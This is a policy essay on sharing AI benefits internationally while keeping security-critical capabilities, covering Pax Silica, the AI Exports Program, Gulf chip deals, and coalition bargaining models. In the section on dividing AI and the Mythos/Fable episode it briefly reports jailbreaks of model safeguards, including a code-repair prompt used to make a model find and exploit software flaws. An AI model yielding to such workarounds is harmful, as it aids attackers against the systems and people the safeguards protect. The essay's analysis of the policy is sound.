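Benefits may be enough when the United States asks for something modest. An ally might agree to stop weaponised AI from spreading within its borders in exchange for monitored access to the best American models. But if China agreed to stop developing extremely advanced AI, it would give up its own programme while the United States kept complete control of a powerful new technology. If Washington then broke its promises, China would have little in return. Subsidies and model access would not reassure Beijing, because Washington could end both. Justen thinks only a credible share of power might reassure it, and that without one China could even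 decide to attack American data centres before the American lead became decisive.

He is probably right about what China would demand, but this makes the deal much harder for the United States to accept. If China could keep the model weights after the United States broke the deal, it could also keep them after breaking the deal itself. Justen also warns that if the United States rewards countries for slowing down their AI programmes, others may speed theirs up to have something to trade.

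### Eight forms of sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options by stage of production. A country can share the resources for developing AI (compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the money made from them.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the giver's geopolitical interests. These motives favour different gifts. Cheap access to a foreign model may be enough for growth, but a country that wants to shape its own AI needs chips, data and trained people. A government seeking diplomatic support may prefer gifts it can withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to coerce weaker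 ones. They note that a giver with geopolitical motives might count this as an advantage.

A coalition that wants to stay ahead also has to consider how much power it gives away with each form of sharing. Sharing cures gives away the least and sharing votes over AI development the most, with the other forms roughly in between.

| Form | What the recipient can do with it | What the provider still controls | What remains if the recipient leaves |
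|---|---|---|---|
| Cures and other finished products | Treat patients, improve harvests | Future supplies | Stocks, and the gains in health or income |
| Money | Buy whatever is for sale | Future payments | Savings and whatever the money bought |
| Monitored model access | Use a general model within set limits | Can watch, slow or stop its use | Past results, and software that needs a new model |
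| Narrow models | Do one job, such as reading medical scans | Everything if the model is a service; little if the recipient has a copy | A working tool, if it has a copy |
| Inference capacity | Run models for a large number of users | Can reduce or end access to its own data centres | Applications and trained staff |
| Chips and data centres | Run and adapt models, and perhaps train them | Future chips and support, and the site if its own company runs it | Buildings, power supply and ageing chips |
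| Weights | Run, change and copy a model | Future versions | The model, permanently |
| Votes over development | Influence or block what the leader builds | Can expel the recipient or ignore the vote | What it learned while it had a vote |

The forms of sharing that transfer the least power are not always the easiest to take back. Vaccines hardly change the balance of power, but nobody can withdraw one from a person who has received it. Access to a frontier model can give a state much more power, yet the developer can cut it off in minutes.

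The provider can also adjust how much power a single form of sharing transfers. Customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which passes their requests to the developer's servers. Justen suggests that the United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers, or limit their speed and the number of copies running at once. It could also offer narrow models, which are easier to test than general ones, for work such as healthcare.

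Money is the most flexible gift, and Dennis and colleagues think recipients may value it more than goods worth the same amount. But it is harder to persuade the giver's voters to support it. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. One alternative is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies might sign while such profits seem remote, but their shareholders would have strong reasons to resist paying later.

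How much control the coalition keeps over shared compute depends largely on whether the recipient rents or owns it. A cloud provider can expand, reduce or withdraw a customer's access. Chips in another country's data centre are much harder to get back. CNAS recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners with "subfrontier" compute. O'Keefe mentions a more speculative option, mechanisms built into exported chips that would block certain risky uses. These would give the provider some control after delivery, but he says nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

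A vote transfers much power only if it is binding. Justen's list of "seats at the table" includes helping to design safety tests, joining ethics commissions and receiving regular updates on American AI development. Most of these are benefits rather than control, since the United States would still make the decisions. The allies in Belfield's joint project would be in a similar position.

O'Keefe's design problem is that sharing has to attract states without arming those that later defect. A recipient has a reason to stay when membership gives it much more than it could keep by leaving. Model weights do badly by this standard because a defector keeps them. Model access and rented compute do better, although a recipient may not trust an offer that the provider can cancel so easily. Binding votes look surprisingly good, since they could be very valuable to a member and a defector would lose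 them at once. But the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to decide, which is probably why nobody has offered them.

### One model, delivered three ways

Suppose a health ministry wants a model to help rural clinics diagnose patients and to translate medical guidance into local languages. The coalition could supply the same model as an online service, as a copy hosted in the country's national data centre, or as weights.

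With the online service, the clinics send their questions to the developer's servers abroad. The ministry needs no AI chips and few engineers, and it gets each improvement as the developer releases it. But patient data may have to leave the country. The developer can monitor use for signs of abuse, and it can end the service overnight. If it did, the ministry would keep its records and trained staff but would have to connect its software to another model. An open-weight model might restore most of the lost capability, because the best ones are not far behind the best closed models. The ministry would still need time to test the replacement and chips to run it.

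A hosted copy keeps patient records in the country. Who could switch it off depends on who runs the servers and holds the encryption keys. If the developer's own staff operate a sealed system, the developer can stop the model remotely, leaving the ministry with only the hardware. If the ministry's administrators have full control, they could go on using the model after the contract ends and perhaps copy the weights. The host government also controls the police, so security that would stop an ordinary thief may not stop the state from entering the building and taking the machines.

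With the weights, the ministry can run the model without an internet connection and adapt it to languages that the developer neglected. The developer sees none of the data and cannot shut the model off. The ministry needs its own chips and engineers, and it would get no new versions after leaving the coalition. The ministry could also remove the model's safeguards or pass a copy to the defence ministry.

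The patients might notice no difference until the ministry and the coalition fell out. If that happened during an epidemic, the clinics could lose the online service when they needed it most, whereas a model run from the ministry's own copy of the weights would keep working. A reasonable compromise would be a sealed copy in the national data centre, with a contract that gave the ministry a year's notice before any switch-off. The ministry would then have time to move its clinics to another model, and the coalition would keep control of the weights. The coalition could also offer the weights of a narrow diagnostic model, which would be much less useful to the defence ministry.

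### The American AI Exports Program

The US government's main scheme for offering AI to other countries works through private companies. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in late 2025 and invited proposals the following spring. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a standing consortium must offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Foreign companies may join unless they are based in China or under Chinese ownership or control.

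The Commerce Secretary, after consulting other departments, decides whether a package serves the national interest. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Each consortium must also name a target market and the foreign competitors there. Its case is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

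Approved packages go into a catalogue for foreign governments and companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) also allows "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a single deal and which need to supply only part of the package. Approved consortia may receive faster export-licence reviews, priority for federal credit and help from American officials in winning contracts. Approval does not guarantee any of this help, which is conditional according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

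*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department had picked 33 consortia by 19 November 2026. The "SI" in the new name reflects the administration's habit of calling AI "super intelligence". The selection gave the department a list of approved sellers, who still had to find buyers to pay for the AI, possibly with American loans. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI. The bank would have to lend far more to make data centres affordable for poorer countries.

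### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition led by the US State Department to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) names seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates attended the launch without signing and signed in January 2026. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. They included the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

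The signatories say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. They also agree on the importance of coordinating how they protect sensitive technology, and intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment. They seek to build networks and data centres free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration contains no budget, chip allowance or timetable, and no penalty for leaving. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the promise of access a reversal of the Diffusion Rule and notes that, as of March, it came with no licensing requirements.

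Members expect benefits from joining. In The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), the Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri said his country would get faster reviews of its investments in the United States, access to technology that many countries lack, and a part in discussions. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes a planned "Pax Pass", which would speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. In August, PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department had launched a programme to speed up such trade.

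The larger projects were still mostly plans in November. One was a 1,620-hectare industrial hub in the Philippines, which would be the first site members developed. According to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), the Philippine government expected to sign the framework agreement by year's end, while activists objected to possible environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities.

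On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not sign. The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and resolved to set up working groups on topics such as supply chains, AI adoption and security.

Pax Silica has a separate statement on AI policy, which 35 countries had signed by the end of June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that these countries commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. O'Keefe and Belfield wanted the coalition to reward countries for regulating frontier AI, but the one the American government has built encourages them to avoid strict regulation.

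### The Gulf agreements and company programmes

The Gulf agreements of May 2025 transfer more power than Pax Silica does. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates covers the annual import of 500,000 advanced chips and includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. CNAS puts the Saudi deals at more than $80 billion in cross-border AI investments, spread over several agreements between companies. These are commercial deals, so American taxpayers do not pay for the chips.

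Both sets of figures are plans and do not show how many chips arrived. In July 2025 the governments were still working out the details, including the security measures. CNAS wanted safeguards to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. Ten months after the deal with the Emirates, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said the two governments were still working closely together on an "AI Acceleration Partnership".

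Hardware abroad can face threats from regional war as well as from the host government. The Iran war halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. A coalition that puts a large share of its compute in the Gulf may have to protect that hardware.

Companies also run smaller programmes. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya, including an innovation lab in Nairobi for local entrepreneurs and organisations developing AI services. Dennis and colleagues cite it as an example of building local skills, which the recipient keeps even if the partnership ends. They also warn that some technology deals require the recipient to use only the provider's cloud services. Under such a deal, a country could gain trained engineers but still find it expensive to change suppliers.

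### Are these benefits or ordinary sales?

Most of these offers are sales by American companies, which US officials support with licences, loans or introductions. When the Emirates joined Pax Silica, Helberg said the two countries were moving beyond "the traditional dynamics of buyer and seller". The published terms show little of this apart from the faster investment reviews and a place in the coalition's meetings.

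Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than for approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Kenya would have bought the same American service without the programme, Washington has given it nothing and has little claim to its support. Dennis and colleagues likewise warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant where markets would spread AI quickly without it.

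The Gulf chip deals are more than ordinary sales because the American government decides who may buy. Permission to import so many chips is valuable even at full price, and the Emirates could not get chips on that scale from another seller. But this permission is a favour only because Washington restricts exports in the first place. Granting relief from its own controls costs Washington much less than aid would, and may earn it less gratitude.

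Pax Silica members cannot count on that relief either. Singapore signed the founding declaration in 2025 and the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. That month, the Commerce Department included it among the countries facing new licence requirements on advanced chips.

In return, partners buy American technology, keep Chinese suppliers out of their networks and cooperate on protecting sensitive goods. This is real support, but it is narrower than the support for democracy that Amodei asked for in 2024. It also serves the commercial interests of the American companies involved.

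Justen's historical model for strategic sharing is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe aid and technology after the Second World War and gained stronger allies and new markets. The American offers of 2025 and 2026 include little that resembles those grants. The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI came closer, with $100 million pledged in 2024 for skills and access to AI in developing countries, but the Saudi deals alone are worth 800 times as much.

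Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* objects that sharing designed around American interests could further concentrate power in the United States and China and leave most other countries with little independence or bargaining power. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes an alternative that combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. This would serve poorer countries better than selling them AI products, but a government would have to pay for it without being sure of political support in return.

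Price alone excludes many people from the existing market. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Even a free model would not have reached most people in Sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37 percent were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues think donors could start immediately with internet infrastructure and applications for health, education and farming, which carry little security risk.

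## Whether shared AI can be kept apart from security-critical AI

A crop-disease app carries little security risk because it does one job. But most of the growth and scientific progress that Amodei promises would come from general-purpose models, which do thousands of different jobs. To share those benefits and keep its military advantage, the coalition has to separate what it shares of this technology from what it keeps to itself.

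### Why general-purpose models resist division

The same skill often has both ordinary and security-critical uses. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help a programmer repair them or a criminal break in, since both tasks require reading the code and noticing what its author missed. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also help an army plan its supplies.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei imagines advanced AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, intelligence and general science. The owner could later turn the scientists into weapons researchers by changing their instructions, without a new factory or training programme, and an outsider might not see any change.

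Even gifts with no military use add to military power if they make the recipient richer. Amodei's dream scenario of 20 percent annual growth would multiply a developing economy about sixfold in ten years. A government that kept spending 2 percent of national income on its armed forces would then have a military budget about six times as large. The coalition could probably tolerate this in a small or friendly country, especially if its own economies were also growing quickly. China is a harder case because its economy is so large. In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposes offering benefits to adversaries that stop competing, but rapid growth in China would pay for a great deal of military power if Beijing started competing again.

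### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, published a theory in 2023 about why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They use two properties to explain it.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When the two look alike, states need closer inspections to catch cheating.

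Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology will learn about much more than the weapons covered by the agreement, including other weapons and trade secrets, so states resist such inspections.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits agreed without inspections | Warships between the world wars: limits agreed, with each navy watching the others |
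| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: no agreement |

Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the 1960s and the 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still used large open launch pads. American intelligence could distinguish them, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections.

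Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner of the table the "dead zone" because states there need intrusive inspections but cannot accept them. They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that agreements had failed for almost every one in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Their reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence for a general law is fairly weak, because only five cases fall in the dead zone and they both devised the theory and scored the cases.

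A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems look alike from outside, and an inspector might need to see algorithms and training data to tell what a system is for. A government would be very unlikely to let a foreign inspector see these if its weapons and its leading companies both depended on them.

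AI can also make it harder to tell military versions of other technologies from civilian ones. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missile launchers to a cargo ship steered by AI and pass it off as a merchant vessel. Vaynman and Volpe expect militaries to convert some civilian AI systems to military use in hours instead of months. They cite the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons.

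Their conclusion counts against plans that rely on an international inspectorate, such as O'Keefe's and Belfield's. But Belfield's agency would mostly check large data centres, training runs and whether a country's safety laws work, all of which are easier to observe than what somebody uses a finished model for. The theory therefore casts more doubt on a promise such as "we will use your AI only for civilian purposes" than on a rule about the size of data centres.

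An entente can also monitor use in a way that treaty inspectors cannot, because an American company that runs the model on its own servers can see what a foreign customer asks. This helps with detection, but it exposes the customer's secrets to the supplier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the company keeps data from customers of that model for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign intelligence service almost certainly would not accept this, though a foreign health ministry might.

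Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or keep records of how they reach decisions. Countries that wanted the cartel's military AI or its security guarantees would have to follow the same rules. These rules could make honest governments' weapons easier to identify, but a dishonest one could run a civilian model in a weapon and leave the watermark off.

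The cartel also depends on conditions that advocates of an entente strategy reject. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if being first to build highly advanced AI gave no state a massive advantage over its rivals, because otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If he is right, the leading powers would have little reason to trust one another's watermarks.

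### Five ways to divide AI

The coalition could still try to control which models other states get, what those models will do, who may use them and how much computing power they have.

The simplest approach is to keep the newest generation and share an older one, which will usually be worse at everything, including hacking. But once a dangerous skill appears, the older generation shared a year later will have it too, and the coalition must then either release that skill or hold back models for longer and longer. Competitors also catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

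A coalition that withholds a model because of its most impressive abilities may find that some of them are already available elsewhere. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). This is a narrow test, since it covers one bug and Mythos found thousands.

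Narrow models avoid part of this problem because a tool that reads X-rays cannot plan a cyberattack. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could give narrow models that mainly help with defence to rivals that agree to limit their riskiest AI projects. Vaynman and Volpe warn, however, that narrow models for discovering drugs could also help with biological weapons. Narrow models also lack the flexibility that makes general models valuable, so a recipient may turn to an open-weight general model instead.

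A developer can keep most of that flexibility by training a general model to refuse certain requests and adding filters. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Users try to get around these safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that get the model to help anyway. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It tries to make jailbreaks hard to find or limit them to a narrow range of requests, and to detect the ones that succeed.

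Requests that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another are hard to filter. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak that worried the US government in June 2026 consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Software companies want the same help every day. A stricter filter would stop more attackers but also block more of these companies.

A developer that vets its users doesn't have to infer their intentions from their requests. It gives the full capability to organisations it trusts and a filtered model to everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing worked this way, but it reached only about 200 organisations. The company thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools, and it would be very hard to vet that many users as carefully. Trust is also difficult to define when the user is a government,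 because a country's cyber defenders may work closely with its spies.

The coalition can limit how much computing power recipient countries get. A country with a few hundred advanced chips can run models for its ministries, but it cannot train a frontier model. Such a limit is attractive because the coalition does not have to guess how recipients intend to use the chips, but it weakens as developers find more efficient methods. Research cited by CNAS found that the compute needed for a given level of capability was halving every eight months. If that continues, two years from now 750 chips could do what takes 6,000 today, and the coalition would have to keep reducing recipients' allowance to hold back the same capability.

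These methods work best in combination, on a model that the developer hosts. Few of them still work once a recipient has the weights and enough chips of its own.

### Who got access to Mythos and Astra

Anthropic tried several of these methods at once in 2026. In early April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, who used it to find security flaws in their own software. Most were American, and Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only one outside the United States.

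The US National Security Agency also got access, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon had collapsed earlier in the year because the company would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. So even when Anthropic withholds a capability from foreigners, the coalition's armed forces may not be able to use it.

European governments noticed they were not on the list, and some experts called for Europe to build its own equivalent. After several weeks of negotiations with the European Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May. The two sides still had to settle the terms. According to Info.sk, one sensitive question was how much access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return. This raises the disclosure problem again, because a private company could end up inspecting those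 systems.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Soon afterwards it released two versions of its next model, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. The release was therefore a very direct test of whether shared AI can be kept apart from security-critical AI.

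The US government decided within days that the safeguards were not good enough. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable look for software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody.

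Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It supports the government having the power to block unsafe models, but argued that this order did not follow a fair and transparent process. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, though it was also better placed than most outsiders to judge the jailbreak.

The government's order excluded people by nationality, so it barred a British security researcher as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. An entente strategy needs to distinguish the coalition from its rivals, which this order did not try to do. The shutdown was also not quite complete. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

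Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission executive vice-president, raised the ban with the Trump administration. In PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), she says Europe needs both access to the most advanced models and stronger AI of its own.

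The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own models or secure access to American ones. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, because the Americans could switch theirs off at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Mythos or Fable. He recommended securing access through contracts tied to investments in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

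The restrictions ended in stages, with Americans first:

- In late June the government let around 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) adds that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.
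- Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. By 10 September ENISA had access and was testing it, more than three months after Anthropic's offer.

Even then, the EU did not get the newest version. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed ENISA would not have Mythos 5.1. One person familiar with the matter said the UK institute had not received it either. If so, even Anthropic's first foreign partner was a version behind, and the company was now restricting access by model version as well as by user.

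Anthropic had also blocked most uses of the workaround Amazon found. The new safeguards moved suspicious users to a weaker model and, the company admitted, would flag more harmless requests. Foreign customers got Fable back, but it was a little less useful for ordinary security work.

In June the government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. In September the company released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, but reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Two competing companies had now released a model generally while holding back some of its hacking ability.

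### Holding back a small part for a short time

These cases give more reason to think that shared AI can be kept apart from security-critical AI than the confusion in June suggests. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users, while only a small number of organisations needed Mythos. A foreign company that wanted help with accounting, translation or most programming lost little by using the filtered version. The coalition could share most of a model's economic value and still keep its most dangerous cyber functions from the public.

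The coalition might not have to withhold security-critical capabilities for long. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. If software companies repair such flaws before attackers have equally good models, the withheld capability becomes less dangerous and Anthropic can release it more widely. A lead of several months could be enough, although repairing flaws already takes longer than finding them. Excluded states also benefit from fixes to browsers and operating systems used worldwide.

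They benefit less if the flaw is in software that only their own hospitals or power companies run, because nobody else is likely to search it for them. A temporary restriction then denies them access during the months when it would be most valuable. ENISA spent more than three of those months negotiating. To keep its partners safe, a coalition would have to admit their defenders at the start, so it would have to decide in advance whom it trusts.

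Holding a capability back for a few months also works better for hacking than for biology. Amodei notes that attackers have a much stronger advantage over defenders in biology, and that a catastrophe could be far worse. Companies can send a software update around the world in a day, but they can't protect people against a new disease that quickly. The coalition might have to withhold some biological capabilities for years, including from researchers who want them for medicine.

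A small, temporary restriction also would not give the coalition the military superiority that Amodei wants. Having better hacking tools for a few months can help a country protect its networks or spy on others, but it is far from enough to overpower a rival's military. The coalition would have to withhold whole generations of general-purpose models, or the chips to run them in large numbers, to gain that kind of advantage. Recipients would then lose much of the economic value that was supposed to win their support.

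## When accepting the bargain pays, and whether its promises can be believed

A country that joins the coalition has to make sacrifices at once, such as dropping a Chinese supplier, passing new laws or closing a research programme. Most of the benefits arrive over many years, and only if the coalition keeps providing them. The country's decision therefore depends on how much the coalition offers and how likely the offer is to last.

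### A condition for joining

A simple inequality can combine these considerations. It is only an illustration with made-up numbers, and none of the entente proposals contains it. A state gains by joining if:

p·G + S − C ≥ V

- G is the value of the benefits that the coalition promises.
- p is the chance that those benefits keep coming.
- S is the value of the penalties the state avoids by joining, such as export controls.
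- C is the cost of compliance, including any capability the state gives up.
- V is the outside option, before subtracting any penalties for refusing.

With G = 10, S = 2, C = 3 and V = 4, the state joins if p is at least 0.5. Each row of the table changes one of these numbers.

| Change from the starting case | Lowest p at which the state joins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A competitor's better offer raises V to 7 | 0.8 |
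| The coalition doubles its promised benefits, so G = 20 | 0.25 |
| Heavier penalties on outsiders raise S to 4 | 0.3 |
| An easier condition lowers C to 1 | 0.3 |
| The state must give up its own frontier programme, so C = 12 | 1.4 (impossible) |

A coalition that few people trust should reduce what it asks of states before it promises them more, because a state multiplies the value of every promise by p, the probability it assigns to the promise being kept. If p is 0.3, raising the promised benefit G from 10 to 12 adds only 0.6 to the value of joining, while reducing the burden of compliance by 2 adds the full 2.

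Penalties also count in full only if the state believes that joining will spare it from them. Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not spare it. A country that joins mainly to avoid punishment also has a reason to look for other suppliers, which raises V and makes leaving easier later.

The last row describes a rival such as China. These benefits can't persuade it to give up its frontier programme, because accepting would leave it worse off even if it trusted the coalition completely. The coalition would have to offer benefits worth at least 14 with complete trust, or at least 28 if p were 0.5. An offer that large would probably have to include a share of power. The coalition could instead ask for much less, such as a limit on the most dangerous work.

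### How membership can tip

S and V also depend on what other countries do. Suppose p is 0.4, so the state in the starting case will join only if S is at least 3. While the coalition is small, the state loses only 2 from exclusion, so it stays out. As more of its trading partners join and apply the same restrictions, that loss rises to 3 and the state joins too. The next country then loses more by staying out. If a few members leave, the loss from exclusion shrinks, which can lead others to leave.

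In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) studied how penalties on outsiders affect membership in climate agreements. Every country gains when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. In his proposed club, members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

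In one example, the target is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and all the other high-income countries are already in the club. Compared with staying out, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff but gain it $44.1 billion with a 4 percent tariff.

Without a tariff, no region joined in any simulation. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 percent or more brought in every region, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff did not. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target while the tariff stays the same, so at high targets most countries prefer to pay the tariff. When few countries join, outsiders also face tariffs in fewer markets. An entente that asked a rival to give up its frontier programme would have the same difficulty, because the rival would lose more by giving up the programme than by accepting the penalty.

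Several of Nordhaus's assumptions fail for an entente:

- **His penalties benefit the countries that impose them.** Small tariffs improve a country's terms of trade, and the model has the United States gaining $23 billion a year even as the club's only member. Export controls cost the sender sales, as the Dutch know well, so the earliest members of an entente lose the most.
- **Nobody retaliates.** Nordhaus assumes that new trade law would forbid it. China has accepted no such rule.
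- **There is only one club.** A country that refuses American AI can turn to Chinese suppliers.
- **Members do not pay one another.** Nordhaus excludes such payments because they make coalitions unstable. Three countries might agree to split a gain of 300 equally, until two of them realise they can take 110 each and leave the third with 80. An entente relies on transfers, and a large recipient could keep threatening to leave unless it got a bigger share.

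A penalty on outsiders would therefore probably do less for an entente than the tariff did in Nordhaus's model. The coalition's control of the chip supply chain is a great advantage, but mainly over countries that want many advanced chips. A government that needs only a translation service can use an open-weight model on modest hardware.

Pax Silica has no penalty for leaving, but so far it has asked so little of its members that they have had little reason to leave. When Nordhaus started his simulations with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty without such penalties, cooperation collapsed every time. Pax Silica could have the same problem if it started requiring expensive export controls from all its members.

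Nordhaus also assumes that countries carry out whatever they agree to, which amounts to setting p at 1.

### Why success makes the promises harder to believe

A deal can fail even if both sides would gain from it and neither has bad intentions. In a commitment problem, one side will later be able to break the deal and lose little by it, and the other side knows this. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why rational governments sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would.

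In one of his models, a state is becoming stronger and will soon be able to demand more from its neighbour. It would like to promise restraint so that the neighbour does not attack first, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. Let q₁ be its chance of winning a war now and q₂ its higher chance later. Let c be the neighbour's cost of fighting, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that the neighbour puts on the next period compared with this one. The neighbour attacks if:

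δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.7, the left side is 0.23. If war does the neighbour damage worth twice everything in dispute in one period, the right side is only 0.02, so the neighbour attacks. Fearon says the neighbour fears the peace it would have to accept once the other state was stronger, so it may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

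Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of war have the same underlying cause, a large and rapid shift in power. His analysis also shows that the rising side cannot credibly promise so much that it would later do better by breaking the deal.

The same limit applies to an entente, although a disappointed recipient would refuse the offer or hedge instead of going to war. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total, and the coalition could take 85 of that once it had a commanding lead. The coalition can credibly promise its partner at most 15 in future benefits. If the partner could get 25 by refusing, the coalition has to provide at least 10 immediately, while it still needs the partner's help.

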